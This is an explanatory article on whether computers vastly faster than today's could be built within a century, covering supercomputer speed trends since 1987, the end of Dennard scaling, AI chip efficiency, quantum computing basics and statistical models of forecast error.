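# Could computers far more powerful than today's be built within a century? Hardware trends since 1987, physical limits and quantum computing

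## What does "far beyond today's computers" mean?

Computing power is the amount of calculation a machine can do in a given time. Between 1987 and 2026, the power of the fastest machines grew several billionfold. Physics and engineering partly determine whether it can grow that much again in the next hundred years, or by a smaller factor that would still change what people can do with computers. The growth also depends on whether people will pay for the machines and their electricity.

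The answer depends a good deal on the measure. A machine can be faster than its rivals at one kind of arithmetic and slower at another, and a company can double its computing power by buying twice as many of the same chips.

### Speed, precision, price and energy

The usual unit of speed is the FLOP/s, short for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 of these per second, a petaFLOP/s 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s 10^18. The TOP500 project, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993, times each machine on LINPACK, a benchmark that requires solving a very large system of linear equations. The fastest machine of 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It kept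 first place in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

That score is for 64-bit arithmetic. The number of bits (zeros and ones) used for each number is called its precision. More bits make a number more exact but require more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to shorter formats, according to *Machine Learning Hardware* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and the hardware behind it. Climate modelers usually want long numbers because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with 8 bits per number, or even 4.

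The ranking changes with the precision of the arithmetic. On a mixed-precision version of LINPACK, where machines do much of the work in shorter numbers, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan, the American machine ranked second on the main list, came first with 16.7. Another benchmark, HPCG, imitates programs that spend much of their time fetching data from memory. LineShine leads on HPCG, but with 22 petaFLOP/s, or 1% of its LINPACK score.

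Single chips show an even wider spread. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip, performs 50 petaFLOP/s in a 4-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* list 33 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 200 teraFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication. The 4-bit speed is about 1,500 times the ordinary 64-bit speed. Comparing an old supercomputer's 64-bit speed with a new AI chip's 4-bit speed can therefore show a thousandfold improvement that comes only from the change in format.

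Price-performance is speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation, as in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024). Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule. A watt is a joule per second, so LineShine's 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt means 52 billion operations per joule. El Capitan gets 61 billion, and KAIROS, a much smaller and slower machine in Toulouse, gets 73 billion, the best on record in June 2026.

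### A core, a chip, an installation, the world

LineShine is fast because it has so many cores working side by side. A core is the part of a processor that carries out one stream of instructions. LineShine has 13.79 million cores, 304 to a chip, on about 45,000 chips. Its LINPACK score works out to roughly 48 teraFLOP/s per chip and 160 gigaFLOP/s per core. Each core runs at 1.55 billion ticks per second, slower than an ordinary laptop's cores, and completes about 100 operations per tick.

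A computer a thousand times faster than LineShine at 64-bit precision might have a thousand times as many cores, or cores that are a thousand times faster. The difference matters because some problems can't be divided into parts that run at the same time. If each step depends on the result of the one before, extra cores sit idle and only faster cores help.

The world's whole stock of AI chips is at the other end of the scale. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains this method and warns that real performance can differ from the specification. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million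 were running. One H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the running stock comes to about 3 × 10^22 operations per second. Dividing that by LineShine's speed would be a mistake, because LineShine's speed is measured in 64-bit operations. The chips are also scattered over many sites and owners, so they could not all work on one problem as a single machine.

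The total stock of computing power also grows much faster than the chips improve, because buyers keep adding more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The growth rate depends on what is measured. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a period in which raw 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold.

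### Doublings and Moore's law

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twelve orders of magnitude is a factor of a trillion. A doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If a computer's speed doubles every two years, it doubles five times in ten years, which makes the computer 32 times faster. At that rate, speed grows by an order of magnitude about every 6.6 years. Ten doublings multiply speed by roughly a thousand (1,024), twenty by roughly a million and forty by roughly a trillion.

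Different measures have different doubling times. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers an older generation of chips, estimates doubling times of 2.3 years for the speed of AI chips, 2.1 for their price-performance and 3.0 for their energy efficiency (operations per joule). If speed doubles every 2.3 years and energy efficiency every 3.0, the power that each chip draws must double about once a decade.

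The best-known doubling time in computing concerns none of these. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted that by 1975 a single silicon chip would hold 65,000 components. He was extrapolating a doubling every year in the number of components at which each component costs least to make, as the original text in Electronics (1965) puts it. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, as the Computer History Museum recounts in *1965*. That is Moore's law in its usual form: the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is a statement about how many parts manufacturers can afford to fit on a chip, and it implies nothing directly about speed. It has held up well as a rough guide. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, which is 22 doublings from 65,000 in 51 years, or one every 2.3 years. (Rubin joins two pieces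 of silicon, which flatters the figure slightly.)

### Three yardsticks

Here, "far beyond today's computers" means a single installation a thousand, a million or a trillion times as fast as LineShine at 64-bit precision. The last column of the table assumes that energy efficiency never improves.

| Machine | Speed (64-bit FLOP/s) | Doublings needed | Time LineShine would need for one second of its work | Power at LineShine's efficiency |
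|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 2.2 × 10^21 | 10 | 17 minutes | 42 gigawatts |
| Millionfold | 2.2 × 10^24 | 20 | 12 days | 42 terawatts |
| Trillionfold | 2.2 × 10^30 | 40 | 32,000 years | 42 million terawatts |

In principle, a thousandfold machine needs no new technology. A thousand copies of LineShine would contain 45 million chips and draw about 22 times as much power as OpenAI's data centers had at the end of 2025 (1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The copies would also need a network that lets them act as one computer, which is a hard problem. A millionfold machine built this way would use about twice as much power as humanity now gets from all sources, and a trillionfold machine would need more than 200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Both therefore depend on computers that do far more computation per joule.

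How much such a machine would change depends on the problem. A weather model divides the air into boxes, and halving both the time step and the width of the boxes in all three dimensions takes 16 times the work. A machine 1,000 times as powerful as today's could therefore make the boxes between five and six times narrower. A millionfold increase in power would allow boxes about 32 times narrower, and a trillionfold increase would allow boxes 1,000 times narrower, enough to shrink them from ten kilometers wide to ten meters. Extra power helps much less with guessing a secret key, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of guesses. A machine a trillion times as powerful could handle keys only 40 bits longer.

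### Why AI forecasters ask

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of computer operations, and models have tended to improve as that number has grown. They have also improved because researchers had better ideas. Both changes happened over the same period, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much models would have improved with more computing alone.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) tried to separate them with a thought experiment. In 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Kokotajlo asks what AI developers could then build by the end of 2020, using only the ideas of 2020. Compute here is a total number of operations, in FLOP, rather than a rate. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and in the story the same project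 gets 10^35.

Kokotajlo sketched five projects for that budget. In one of them, developers train a game-playing network the size of a human brain on all 30,000 games in an online store. In another, they simulate a crudely scanned brain for a year and tune the simulation over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each. He gave a 90% probability that the scenario would produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

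Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, had built a model that starts from a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a transformative system with current knowledge. It then factors in falling costs, rising budgets and new ideas to arrive at a date. The median of her distribution was roughly 10^35 FLOP, which amounts to answering 50% where Kokotajlo answered 90%. He calculated that raising her 50% only to 80% would move her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

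In the comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the case of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Running the brain-tuning project on worms, with 100 generations of 100 brains living for a day each, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or $3 worth of computing, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder per neuron because they have so few cells that their genes can specify each one individually. That may be right, but it only defends the brain simulation, which Kokotajlo already thought was the weakest of his five projects. Shah's objection applies more broadly, because faster computers may just produce meaningless results sooner when researchers don't know how to set a problem up.

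The experiment is now dated, because developers have since had both more computing and newer ideas. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the largest training run with an estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about four orders of magnitude above Kokotajlo's starting point and about eight below 10^35. At its LINPACK speed, LineShine would need 1.4 billion years to perform 10^35 operations. A machine a million times faster would need 1,400 years, and one a trillion times faster would need about half a day.

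Forecasters still use these units, though often more loosely. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six orders of magnitude of "effective compute" in the first year after AI fully automates research inside an AI company. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so it could grow a millionfold without computers becoming a million times more powerful.

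### Two roles for quantum physics

Quantum physics matters here in two unrelated ways. It limits how far engineers can usefully shrink the transistors in ordinary chips, because electrons leak through barriers that are only a few atoms thick. It is also the basis of quantum computers, a different kind of machine that calculates with quantum states themselves.

A quantum computer's basic unit is the quantum bit, or qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the "amplitudes" α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination. A full description of n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes, or about 10^15 for just 50 qubits. But measuring 50 qubits yields only 50 ordinary bits, at random, so the amplitudes are no use by themselves,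 despite the popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. They become useful because, unlike probabilities, they can be negative and cancel one another. A quantum algorithm is a series of steps that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to arrange this only for some problems, so a quantum computer has no single speed in FLOP/s to compare with the three yardsticks.

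## How much faster have computers become since 1987?

The Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for running scientific programs on very fast computers, began in 1987 with a dispute over whether thousands of processors could usefully share one problem. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding processors. If a fraction s of a program's work must be done one step at a time, p processors speed the program up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p), which never exceeds 1/s. When 1% of the work is serial, even a million processors are less than 100 times as fast as one.

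In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM, tired of hearing about million-processor machines that nobody had shown to work, offered $100 for a 200-fold speedup on a real problem. Gordon Bell, who then ran the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, added a $1,000 prize. According to *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* (Bell, Bailey and colleagues), neither man expected a winner, but a team at Sandia National Laboratories won both prizes in the first year. Its programs ran 400 to 600 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. The team had noticed that people with bigger machines run bigger problems. As a problem grows, the parallel part of the work usually grows faster than the serial part, so the serial fraction s shrinks and the maximum speedup rises.

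### A factor of 4.9 billion

The fastest program the prize recognized that year was a model of the world's oceans by Robert Chervin of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. It ran at 0.45 billion FLOP/s on a Cray X-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time. In 2026, LineShine scored 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on LINPACK. Both machines worked with 64-bit numbers. LineShine was about 4.9 billion times as fast, which amounts to 32 doublings in 39 years. Speed therefore grew by an average of 77% a year, doubling every 1.2 years.

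This comparison overstates LineShine's advantage because it sets an application against a benchmark, and real programs seldom keep a machine as busy as LINPACK does. The 2016 prize went to a simulation of the atmosphere that ran at 7.95 petaFLOP/s on all 10.5 million cores of Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine. That was less than 9% of TaihuLight's LINPACK score of 93 petaFLOP/s. In most other years since 1993, the winning program reached between a quarter and all of the top machine's LINPACK speed.

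The objection has a fairly small effect on the growth rate. If LineShine ran its best application at a tenth of its LINPACK speed, the gain since 1987 would be a factor of 490 million and the doubling time 1.35 years. Its score on HPCG, a benchmark limited mostly by memory speed, gives a gain of 49 million times and a doubling time of 1.5 years. Over 39 years, a hundredfold error in the final speed changes the doubling time by about four months.

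The main table in the paper on the prize by Bell and colleagues has columns headed gigaflops, but the values from 1993 onward are in teraflops. The winner's speed therefore seems to fall from 5 in 1992 to 0.06 in 1993, though the paper's appendix gives 60 gigaflops for 1993. Read as gigaflops, the table's figure for TaihuLight is a thousand times too low. The table also lists the 1987 figure of 0.45 gigaflops beside the Sandia team's nCUBE, while the appendix lists it for the ocean model on the Cray. The appendix is almost certainly right, since 1,024 nCUBE processors at 0.35 million FLOP/s each come to only 0.36 gigaflops.

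### The slowdown

Growth was much faster in the earlier decades than it has been recently. The table starts from the ocean model and then uses the LINPACK speed of the top machine. (In 1993 the choice hardly matters, because the prize-winning program ran as fast as LINPACK.)

| Period | Machine at the end | Its speed (64-bit FLOP/s) | Gain over the period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
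|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | CM-5 | 6.0 × 10^10 | 133 | 2.26 | 0.9 years |
| 1993–2006 | BlueGene/L | 2.8 × 10^14 | 4,700 | 1.92 | 1.1 years |
| 2006–2016 | TaihuLight | 9.3 × 10^16 | 331 | 1.79 | 1.2 years |
| 2016–2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 24 | 1.37 | 2.2 years |

The rest of the list has slowed too. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008. In November 2020 the 500 machines had a total speed of 2.43 exaFLOP/s, and the slowest ran at 1.32 petaFLOP/s (TOP500, 2020). By June 2026 the total was 18.74 exaFLOP/s and the slowest machine ran at 2.66 petaFLOP/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). The total grew by about 44% a year, but the speed needed to get onto the list grew by only 13%.

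Owners are also replacing machines less often. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the lowest number TOP500 (2026) has recorded, "by a wide margin". The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 a year earlier.

AI data centers are absorbing the new chips, which partly explains the low turnover (Shilov, 2026, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*). The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate in *Trends in AI* (2026). That is a peak of about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, though LINPACK doesn't measure 8-bit operations. The list is also missing some top systems because China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021. Two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through Gordon Bell Prize papers but never appeared on the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the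 TOP500 with a CPU only supercomputer*.

So the TOP500 probably understates what engineers could build in 2026 if someone paid for the fastest possible 64-bit machine. But changed priorities don't explain the whole slowdown. Growth began to fade more than a decade before the AI boom, and the cause was the transistors.

### More cores, more work per tick, more power

The Cray that ran the ocean model had four processors, each doing about 112 million operations per second. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, each doing 160 billion. The 4.9-billion-fold increase is therefore a factor of 3.4 million from having more cores, multiplied by a factor of 1,400 from faster ones. Even the second factor comes mostly from parallelism. LineShine's clock ticks 1.55 billion times a second, about 14 times faster than the Cray's, which ticked a little over 100 million times. The remaining factor of 100 comes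 from each LineShine core doing about 100 operations per tick, on different numbers at once, while a Cray processor running the ocean model did about one.

Roughly 22 of the 32 doublings came from more cores, 7 from more operations per tick and 4 from a faster clock (these sum to 33 because of rounding). The split depends heavily on the starting point, which here is a Cray processor, about the best available in 1987. Compared with one of Sandia's cheap nCUBE processors, a LineShine core is 455,000 times as fast, and the number of cores has grown only 13,000-fold.

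Amdahl's law limits how much a program can gain from all this parallelism. A program can reach half of LineShine's combined speed only if its serial part is smaller than about one part in 14 million. Weather and fluid simulations, unlike many other programs, can come close to this because each patch of air or water mostly affects its neighbors.

Larger budgets contributed as well. In 1989 the winning program, which processed seismic data, ran at 6 billion FLOP/s and achieved 500 million FLOP/s per million dollars, which implies the machine cost about $12 million. The fastest computer bought in 2000 cost more than $100 million, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer design. An $800 phone now matches its speed. But in the 1990s, falling prices contributed more than rising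 budgets. By 1997 a cluster of 16 ordinary Intel processors delivered 18 billion FLOP/s per million dollars, 36 times the 1989 figure. The speed of the winning program rose 72-fold over the same eight years, so bigger purchases and other factors account for only about a doubling, before adjusting for inflation.

The Cray drew a few hundred kilowatts and LineShine draws 42 megawatts, roughly a hundred times as much. The remaining speedup, a factor of about 50 million, came from doing more operations per joule. Higher power has accounted for a larger share of recent gains. TaihuLight drew about 15 megawatts, so the 24-fold speedup since 2016 came from using 2.7 times as much power with 8.6 times the energy efficiency. The number of cores rose only 1.3-fold in that decade, but each core became about 18 times as fast by doing more per clock cycle, while clock speed hardly changed.

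### Why the clock stopped

For about thirty years, engineers could shrink transistors to make chips faster without making them hotter. In 1974, Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, described the rule behind this, now called Dennard scaling.

Alameldeen and Shriraman (2022), in *Impact of Technology on Computer Architecture*, give the power a circuit uses for switching as proportional to ½CV²f, where C is the capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch the circuit at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the number of clock ticks per second. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of k, the capacitance falls by a factor of k and V² falls by a factor of k², while the shorter transistor can switch k times as fast. Power per transistor is therefore multiplied by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors fit on the same area,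 the heat per square millimeter stays the same. With k at 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next, a chip got twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock without any extra heat.

The rule failed around 2005 because the voltage could not keep falling. Some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and the leakage grows very quickly as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Across hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage became a large part of a chip's power use, and low voltages also made the circuits less reliable. Voltage stopped falling at around one volt. If V stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by k, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so heat per area doubles with every generation. Chips were already close to the limit of affordable cooling.

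In 2004 Intel canceled its projects for faster single-core processors and turned to chips with several cores, which can use less power for the same work. A core with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage, so by the power formula its power use falls, in the ideal case, with the cube of its speed. Two cores at half speed then do the same work as one at full speed with a quarter of the power, if the work can be split evenly between them.

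Adding cores didn't fully restore the old pace either. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, heat per area still rises by k, or 40%, each generation. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, described a 24-core Intel chip that used 165 watts at 2.2 billion ticks per second. One core running alone could reach 3.4 billion, but all 24 at that speed would have needed 255 watts. He estimated that a later chip with room for 64 cores could keep only 46 of them on within a 180-watt limit.

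In their textbook, Hennessy and Patterson show the effect on ordinary programs by tracking the best processors on a standard set of tests that use whole numbers. The rates come from an earlier edition of the same chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019).

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | Better transistors did most of the work |
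| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Simpler instructions, several of them in progress at once, and a clock that sped up by almost 40% a year |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Dennard scaling ended, and clock growth fell below 2% a year |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | Amdahl's law limited the use of extra cores |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | Transistor counts grew more slowly |

Since 2007, the best scores behind these rates have come from software that automatically spreads some of the work over several cores, typically four. The rates are therefore not purely single-core, though people usually quote them that way. The 2026 edition, which includes newer chips, revises the last row to 9% growth a year since 2015, a doubling every eight years. Many of the newer chips have eight cores, which may account for some of the revision.

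Even the higher, revised rates compound to a factor of only about 15 from 2003 to 2022, whereas 52% a year would have given about 2,900. Problems that must run one step at a time have gained little of the speedup seen in supercomputers since 2003.

### AI chips

Chips for AI have improved faster, because neural networks need enormous numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that their speed in 16-bit operations doubled every 2.3 years, a rise of 36% a year. The comparison over time is fair because the number format stays the same. The speed of the top computer on the TOP500 list grew at almost exactly the same rate from 2016 to 2026.

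The energy efficiency of leading AI chips rose by 40% a year, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). At that rate, efficiency doubles every two years, compared with every three in Epoch AI's older estimate, perhaps because the newer estimate covers only leading chips. The rate is also higher than the 24% a year by which LineShine improved on TaihuLight. An H100 does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, 27 times LineShine's 64-bit figure, though this compares one chip's theoretical peak with the measured performance of a whole machine.

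Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, it grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of generation would be thin evidence for a trend on their own, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. Its price-performance is therefore 37 times as high, which also works out to growth of 49% a year over the nine years.

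These are again peak speeds. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay for them, without the margin an outside buyer would pay, so they look cheaper than Nvidia's.

### Shorter numbers and specialized circuits

At 36% a year, a chip becomes about 16 times as fast in nine years, but the GB300 is 200 times as fast as the P100. Most of the remaining factor of about 12 probably came from circuits built only to multiply large grids of numbers, and from the shorter number formats those circuits handle.

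Epoch AI tries to remove the effect of shorter formats by counting "bit-operations", the number of operations times the number of bits in each. A 4-bit operation then counts for a sixteenth of a 64-bit one. Nvidia's Rubin does about 1,500 times as many 4-bit operations as ordinary 64-bit ones. By this measure, a factor of 16 comes from the shorter numbers, and the remaining factor of 95 reflects how much of the chip Nvidia gave to low-precision matrix multiplication.

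The adjustment is probably too small. In Hennessy's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one takes 1.1, so halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy by more than a factor of three. Some of the 49% yearly gain in price-performance therefore probably comes from using shorter numbers.

Specialized circuits save energy mainly by avoiding work other than arithmetic. When an ordinary processor multiplies two 32-bit numbers, the multiplication uses about 8% of the energy. The rest is used to fetch and decode the instruction and move the numbers around. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes even more energy, 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. Google's first AI chip, the TPU of 2015, had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that passed numbers directly to their neighbors, so the chip could use each number up to 256 times after fetching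 it once. Control circuits took up 2% of the TPU, compared with 30% of an ordinary Intel core.

Low-precision arithmetic also speeds up some scientific computing. In the mixed-precision version of LINPACK, a machine finds a rough answer with short numbers and then corrects it to 64-bit accuracy. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from Nvidia's AI chips, runs this version 24.4 times as fast as the ordinary one. LineShine, which has no special low-precision circuits, runs it only 3.6 times as fast. The method works only when the errors can be corrected with little computation, which isn't possible in many simulations.

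Neither kind of gain can go on for long. Going from 64 bits to 4 took four halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. If the multiplication uses 8% of the energy, removing everything else cuts energy use by a factor of 12 at most, and designers can do that only once. They can still build special chips for other problems, and Hennessy and Patterson's textbook calls specialization the only path left to large improvements. Anton 2, which David E. Shaw's research group built in 2014 to simulate the motion of molecules, was 180 times as fast at that job as any other kind of computer. But it was only 4.5 times as fast as Anton 1, the group's first such machine, from 2009. After the group had switched to special hardware, its progress was about 35% a year, much like everyone else's.

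## What does the trend give if it runs for another century?

Between 1987 and 2026 the speed of the fastest computers grew by an average of 77% a year. At that rate, the fastest machine of 2126 would be about 10^25 times as fast as LineShine, far beyond even the trillionfold (10^12) yardstick. At the 37% a year of the last ten years, it would be about 10^14 times as fast. A single processor core that gained 3.5% a year, as the best seemed to in the late 2010s, would be only 31 times as fast after a century.

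The table shows when each trend would reach the three yardsticks. For the single-core trend, each yardstick is a multiple of the speed of one of today's cores.

| Trend | Growth per year | Gain in 100 years | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine, 1987–2026 | 77% | 10^25 | 2038 | 2050 | 2074 |
| Fastest machine, 2016–2026 | 37% | 10^14 | 2048 | 2070 | 2113 |
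| Fastest machine, 2022–2026 | 19% | 3 × 10^7 | 2066 | 2106 | 2186 |
| Its energy efficiency, 2016–2026 | 24% | 2 × 10^9 | 2058 | 2090 | 2154 |
| Single core, from 2015 | 3.5% | 31 | 2227 | 2428 | 2829 |

The first three rows all describe the speed of the world's fastest machine, but they differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude. The third row starts from Frontier, an American machine that ran LINPACK at 1.102 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). LineShine is twice as fast, but both machines do 52 billion operations per joule, so the doubling came entirely from drawing more power. Two machines four years apart are a poor basis for a trend. But a forecast based on the early years would be just as wrong in the other direction. Horst Simon said in a 2014 talk, *Usable Exascale and Beyond Moore’s Law*, that the top systems had doubled in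 speed about every year until 2004. At that rate, speed would increase by a factor of 10^30 in a century.

The energy-efficiency row applies to a machine that never draws more than LineShine's 42 megawatts. The 37% trend reaches the yardsticks sooner because it also includes growth in power use, which rose by a factor of 2.7 in ten years. If power use kept growing at that rate for another century, the fastest machine would draw about 0.9 terawatts, roughly a quarter of the world's current electricity use.

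### How forecast error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wrong a forecast like this is likely to be and tested their answer on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer.

They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

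y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation K, which measures how erratic the technology is. The cost does not tend to return to the old trend line after a shock, so one bad year raises the cost in every later year.

The forecaster doesn't know μ. She averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. The expected square of her error, E², is then

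E² = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong and repeating the mistake every year. (The fraction in the middle allows for having to estimate K as well, and is close to 1 for a long record.)

With a 39-year record and a 100-year horizon, τ is 100 and τ²/m is 256. The second term is larger, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. The full expression gives E = 19.4K. Farmer and Lafond put K at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory. Dividing by 2.3 to convert natural logarithms to powers of ten gives a standard error of 2.0 orders of magnitude for transistors and 3.2 for DRAM.

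Those figures are too small, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors they observed by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, with a weight of 0.63. This nearly doubles E² and raises the standard errors to 2.8 and 4.4 orders of magnitude. Over ten years, the standard error for transistors would be only half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three.

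If supercomputer speed is as erratic as the cost of transistors, two standard errors on either side of the trend's 25 orders of magnitude give a range of 19 to 30. If it is as erratic as the cost of memory, the range is 16 to 34. Either comparison is only a guess. Both ranges are well above the 12 orders of magnitude needed for the trillionfold machine. But a century at the rate of the last ten years would give 14 orders of magnitude, which is below both ranges.

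Either the last decade was unlucky or the drift has changed, and the model assumes that the drift is constant. The same forecast made in 2016, using only the previous 29 years, would have predicted a gain of about 740-fold by 2026, because speed had grown by 94% a year. The actual gain was 24-fold. With the transistor figure for K, the model would produce a miss that large about once in a hundred forecasts, and with the memory figure about once in eleven. Those odds alone wouldn't settle whether the drift has changed, but the slowdown also has a known cause, the end of Dennard scaling.

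A forecaster could therefore use only the last ten years of data, but the error would be much larger because τ²/m rises from 256 to 1,000. Even with the lower, transistor figure, the range within two standard errors of 14 orders of magnitude would then run from roughly a thousandfold gain to a gain of 10^24.

No one has tested the model over anything close to a century. Farmer and Lafond tested it with 6,391 forecasts, none more than 20 years ahead, because few of their data series were long enough to check longer forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but at the longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

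Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used only past costs, and they were still informative two decades ahead. Over a century, such forecasts lose precision, but they aren't hopeless. Ed Regis, a science writer, argued in Scientific American's *Computing in 2165* that the path of technology depends on so many decisions and inventions that we can only find out where it leads by waiting. The historian George Dyson told him that "any prediction will be wrong". That's fair for details such as what the machines will be made of, but the cost forecasts didn't depend on those details.

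### Progress by the year or by the unit

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a different pattern, in which the cost of an airplane depended on how many had already been built. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared this law with steady improvement over time for 51 products. In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 44% with each doubling of the total number ever made, and the cost of DRAM fell by 38%.

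The two laws gave almost equally good forecasts and often went wrong together. This is because if cost is proportional to N^(−w), where N is cumulative production, and N grows as e^(rt), then cost falls exponentially, as e^(−wrt). For transistors, w was 0.849 and r was 0.582, so Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost falls by 0.494 a year. The measured fall was 0.498, which means cost fell 39% a year. Cumulative production also smooths out booms and slumps in sales, which makes the two laws even harder to tell apart.

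Over a century, forecasts from Wright's law and from a steady time trend could diverge widely. An r of 0.582 means that the number of transistors ever made grew by 79% a year, and a hundred years of that growth would multiply it by about 10^25. If growth slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would have costs falling by only 8% a year, and a thousandfold reduction would take 85 years rather than 14. A steady time trend would predict the same fall in costs however slowly production grew. Wright's law therefore seems the safer guide to the long run, because it makes the forecaster account for demand for the transistors.

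Lafond and colleagues point out a weakness in forecasting costs from production. Cheaper chips sell better, so some of the link between cost and production probably exists because lower costs raise sales. To that extent, making more chips won't make them cheaper. Their tests also used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

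In 1987 Gordon Bell, who founded the prize for fast scientific programs, forecast a tenfold gain from parallelism by 1992 and a hundredfold gain by 1997, as he recalls in *Gordon Bell Prize, Three Decades* (Bell, 2017). The first team to win the prize exceeded both forecasts, with speedups of 400 to 600. By 1997 ASCI Red, a machine at an American weapons laboratory, had 9,152 computers working together.

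Other researchers at the time claimed that a millionfold gain would come by 2002. That year the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese supercomputer, had 5,120 processors. A Bell Prize program first used more than a million cores in 2013, on Sequoia, so the claim was eleven years early.

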